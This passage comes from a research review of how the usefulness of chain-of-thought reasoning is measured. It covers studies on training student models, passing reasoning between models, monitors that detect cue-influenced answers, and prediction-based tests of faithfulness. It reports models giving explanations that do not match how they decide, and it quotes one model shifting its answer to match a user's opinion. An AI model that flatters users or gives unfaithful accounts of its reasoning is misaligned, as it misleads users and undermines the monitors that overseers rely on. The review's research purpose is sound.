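Language models seemed to benefit much more than the human participants did. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. However, the judges could decline to predict, while the participants had to guess every time. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on one kind of yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error, so an explanation could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to answer. Hong and Roth found that a judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time,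 so gains for a language model are weak evidence of gains for people.

### Training a student model

Reasoning that is easier to read can be less useful for training. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlap in time, using four kinds of CoT: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct steps generated by a program. R1's reasoning led to the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's steps generally led to the lowest.

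They also recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of CoT, to rate five examples. These ratings reversed the order, with R1's reasoning receiving 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on every measure of interpretability and the programmed steps receiving 4.6 to 4.9. Participants also found R1's reasoning far more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31).

This is good evidence that a CoT needn't be pleasant to read to be good training material, but weaker evidence that being hard to read helps. R1's reasoning is also much longer, and a student model that learns to write at length gets more computation before it answers. Comparing texts of equal length would separate the effect of length from the effect of being hard to read.

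One of the ratings is called faithfulness, but it measures whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it fits the facts in the passage, which doesn't show whether R1 used the reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues also did not ask people to predict a model's behaviour, so the ratings are closer to plausibility than to any of the three kinds of usefulness.

A longer account of the work includes a more direct test of whether the content of a CoT matters. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on correct answers alone, on correct answers with correct steps, and on correct answers with deliberately wrong steps in the same layout. These are the students' accuracies in percent:

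| Student | Question set | Answers only | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA (time) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO (web searches) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI (short stories) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
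| Llama 3.2 1B | bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on wrong steps worked better than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and training on answers alone worked better than training on correct steps in five. So an improvement in a student's accuracy doesn't show that it learned from the meaning of the reasoning, since the layout or the correct answers alone may have been enough. These were simple two-part steps, and the result might not hold for long mathematical arguments.

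### Passing reasoning to another model

A model can also use another model's CoT without any training. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four weaker models the reasoning of three stronger ones on competition mathematics (AIME), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). With the complete CoT, the weaker models nearly matched the accuracy of the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic.

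If usefulness is the receiver's gain in accuracy, it is almost the same as the writer's accuracy. SmolLM3-3B solved 40% of the AIME problems alone. The three stronger models solved 84%, 77% and 70%, so their CoTs would raise its accuracy by about 44, 37 and 30 points. The three models' accuracies would be enough to rank their CoTs without running the experiment.

Much of the gain comes from receivers copying the stated answer. Cheng and colleagues cut each CoT into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the CoT stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before that point, which suggests that a partial CoT can help even before it states the answer.

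The 88.1% probably overstates that help. The receivers could solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone, and they tried again each time another part appeared, so some first successes would have come early without help. Subtracting the receivers' success rate over the same number of unaided attempts would give a fairer figure. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the answer appeared even when receivers had to answer immediately, probably because they could often answer correctly without help.

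Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, come closer to holding the writer's accuracy constant. They gave CoT from four sender models to seven receiver models on arithmetic, word problems, science and common sense. To measure benefit, they kept only the questions that all four senders had answered correctly, and counted how many of a receiver's own mistakes the CoT repaired. The senders' average repair rates differed by only 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set, while the receivers' differed by 34 to 50.

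This fits the idea that accuracy explains most of the differences between writers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. It also means that a usefulness score depends on the reader at least as much as on the CoT. A developer who tests CoTs on one student model could rank them differently after testing them on another. Aggarwal and colleagues found that rankings of senders by how much they helped were only weakly correlated across receivers, with an average rank correlation of 0.13.

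Some of the differences between receivers may come from the answer format. Alone, Gemma 3 12B supposedly answered correctly only 50 of the 757 science questions, far fewer than guessing among four options would give, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B answered 524 correctly. If Gemma 3's answers were right but in the wrong format, a CoT could "repair" its mistakes by showing it the right format.

The arithmetic results are also hard to reconcile. Falcon 3 10B reached the sender's answer on 97% of all 1,319 questions, but repaired only 49% of its own 688 mistakes. That leaves about 350 questions on which its answer differed from the sender's correct one, so overall agreement should be at most 73%. The two tests must have differed, perhaps because one left the final answer in the CoT and the other removed it.

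The same receivers also read CoTs into which the sender had inserted an error. In the published averages, receivers with higher repair rates tended to be misled less often. Across the seven receivers, the repair rate and the rate at which false reasoning overturned a correct answer correlate at −0.94 for arithmetic, −0.87 for word problems, −0.77 for science and −0.83 for common sense. A receiver that copied whatever it read would instead have high rates of both. Abler receivers probably do better on both measures. Benefit and resistance to error are linked here, but both belong to the receiver, so the correlations can't show whether useful CoTs come from robust models.

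### Helping a reviewer

A reviewer needs the CoT to reveal something the answer doesn't. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write CoTs from which a second model could predict their answers to changed questions. In one version, the original prompt contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question left it out. To predict the answer without the cue, the second model had to work out whether the cue had made a difference.

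They scored the monitor by

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})},$$

which is 0 for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four question sets. On one of them, the monitor caught 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

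Neither leaked answers nor longer CoTs explain this improvement well. A monitor that saw only the model's answers did not improve, and in a similar experiment the average CoT shortened from 137 words to 133. The content of the CoTs did change. For example, when asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, the trained model argued that it was, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's preferred answer.

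In the other version of the training, a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the improvement came from the answers becoming easier to predict without the CoT, which is closer to a gain in consistency than in the usefulness of the CoT.

### Do the three kinds belong together?

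Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two versions of their training. A model that learned to reveal cues did not become easier to predict on ordinary changed questions, nor did training on those questions make a model reveal cues more. Since both versions used the same reward and differed mainly in how the questions changed, this is the best evidence that helping a reviewer differs from helping someone predict a model in general. But ordinary prediction was hard to improve even with direct training, so slight transfer would have been easy to miss.

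Reasoning that revealed one kind of influence also didn't necessarily reveal another. With Qwen3-235B, training raised the monitor's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

No study has measured all three kinds of help on the same CoTs, so their correlations are unknown. Averaging them would still be a mistake, because how well a CoT teaches a student depends heavily on the student, and a model that gives away the right answer can greatly help a weaker model while giving a reviewer no information.

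### When prediction counts as faithfulness

Suppose someone replaces the elephant with a duck. The model's original CoT put the horse at half a tonne and the cat and goat far below it, so a reader would expect the model to choose the horse. A model that compares weights would do so, but one that always chooses the second option would choose the duck, and the failed prediction would show that its CoT was unfaithful. Prediction is useful to the reader here, and it also tests whether the CoT describes how the model decides.

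Researchers give the same measurement different names. Hong and Roth call it usefulness and explicitly don't claim that it shows faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be a person. A complete copy of a model's weights, for instance, would be enough to predict its behaviour perfectly, but no person could use it that way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) go further and use prediction as the test of faithfulness.

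They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a real case that differed in at most two features, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

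If the predictors' accuracy rises from 70% to 79% with the explanation, the score is 0.30. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, which equals gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The predictors always saw the original answer, so the gain can't come from the explanation revealing it. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car continue towards four men was the principle of not intervening, but it intervened when the men and women swapped places.

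A reader can predict a model's answers correctly from an unfaithful explanation. If a model judges animals by size but explains its answers in terms of weight, a reader of the explanation will predict those answers correctly for almost any set of animals. Only a case where size and weight don't match, such as a huge inflatable elephant, would reveal the difference.

Mayne and colleagues tested this worry by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes scored 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the models' own explanations, so explanations from a model with no access to the original computation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points were statistically reliable in all five model families and are the strongest sign that the explanations contain something specific to the model. Fluent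 style can't easily explain this difference, since the substitutes came from equally strong models. Faithfulness could contribute more than the difference suggests, because models with similar training may reach their answers in similar ways, and one model's explanation could then be true of another.

The score also depends on stability, since nobody can fully predict a model whose answers change between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest score each of two models could reach given its instability. Qwen3-32B scored 0.356 out of a possible 0.778, and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.349 out of a possible 0.910. The scores are almost equal, but Qwen achieved 46% of its maximum and Gemma 38%. Part of what looks like usefulness or faithfulness is therefore consistency, which is close to robustness.

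### The missing correlations

A multitrait-multimethod matrix needs usefulness, faithfulness and robustness scores for the same texts. Most of its cells for usefulness are empty:

| Kind of usefulness | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer to the same question | None. Hase and colleagues compare LAS with quality ratings | None |
| Predicting answers to changed questions | None. Chen and colleagues compare precision with plausibility, and Mayne and colleagues use prediction as the faithfulness score | None. Mayne and colleagues estimate the effect of unstable answers for two models |
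| Training a student model | Only the nine configurations in the study by Yeo and colleagues | Only the same nine configurations |
| Helping another model answer | None. Cheng and colleagues compare the benefit with accuracy and leaked answers | None. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the receiver's resistance to errors |
| Helping a reviewer | None. Hase and Potts use the monitor's success as the faithfulness score | None |

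Two of the faithfulness cells are empty because a single score measures both faithfulness and usefulness, so a correlation between them would be meaningless. Filling these cells requires a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on a reader's prediction, such as one based on adding mistakes to the same CoTs or on tasks whose answers reveal the computation. The robustness cells don't have this problem, so researchers could fill them by rewording the questions in any of these studies and checking whether the models with the most useful CoTs also give the same answers as before.
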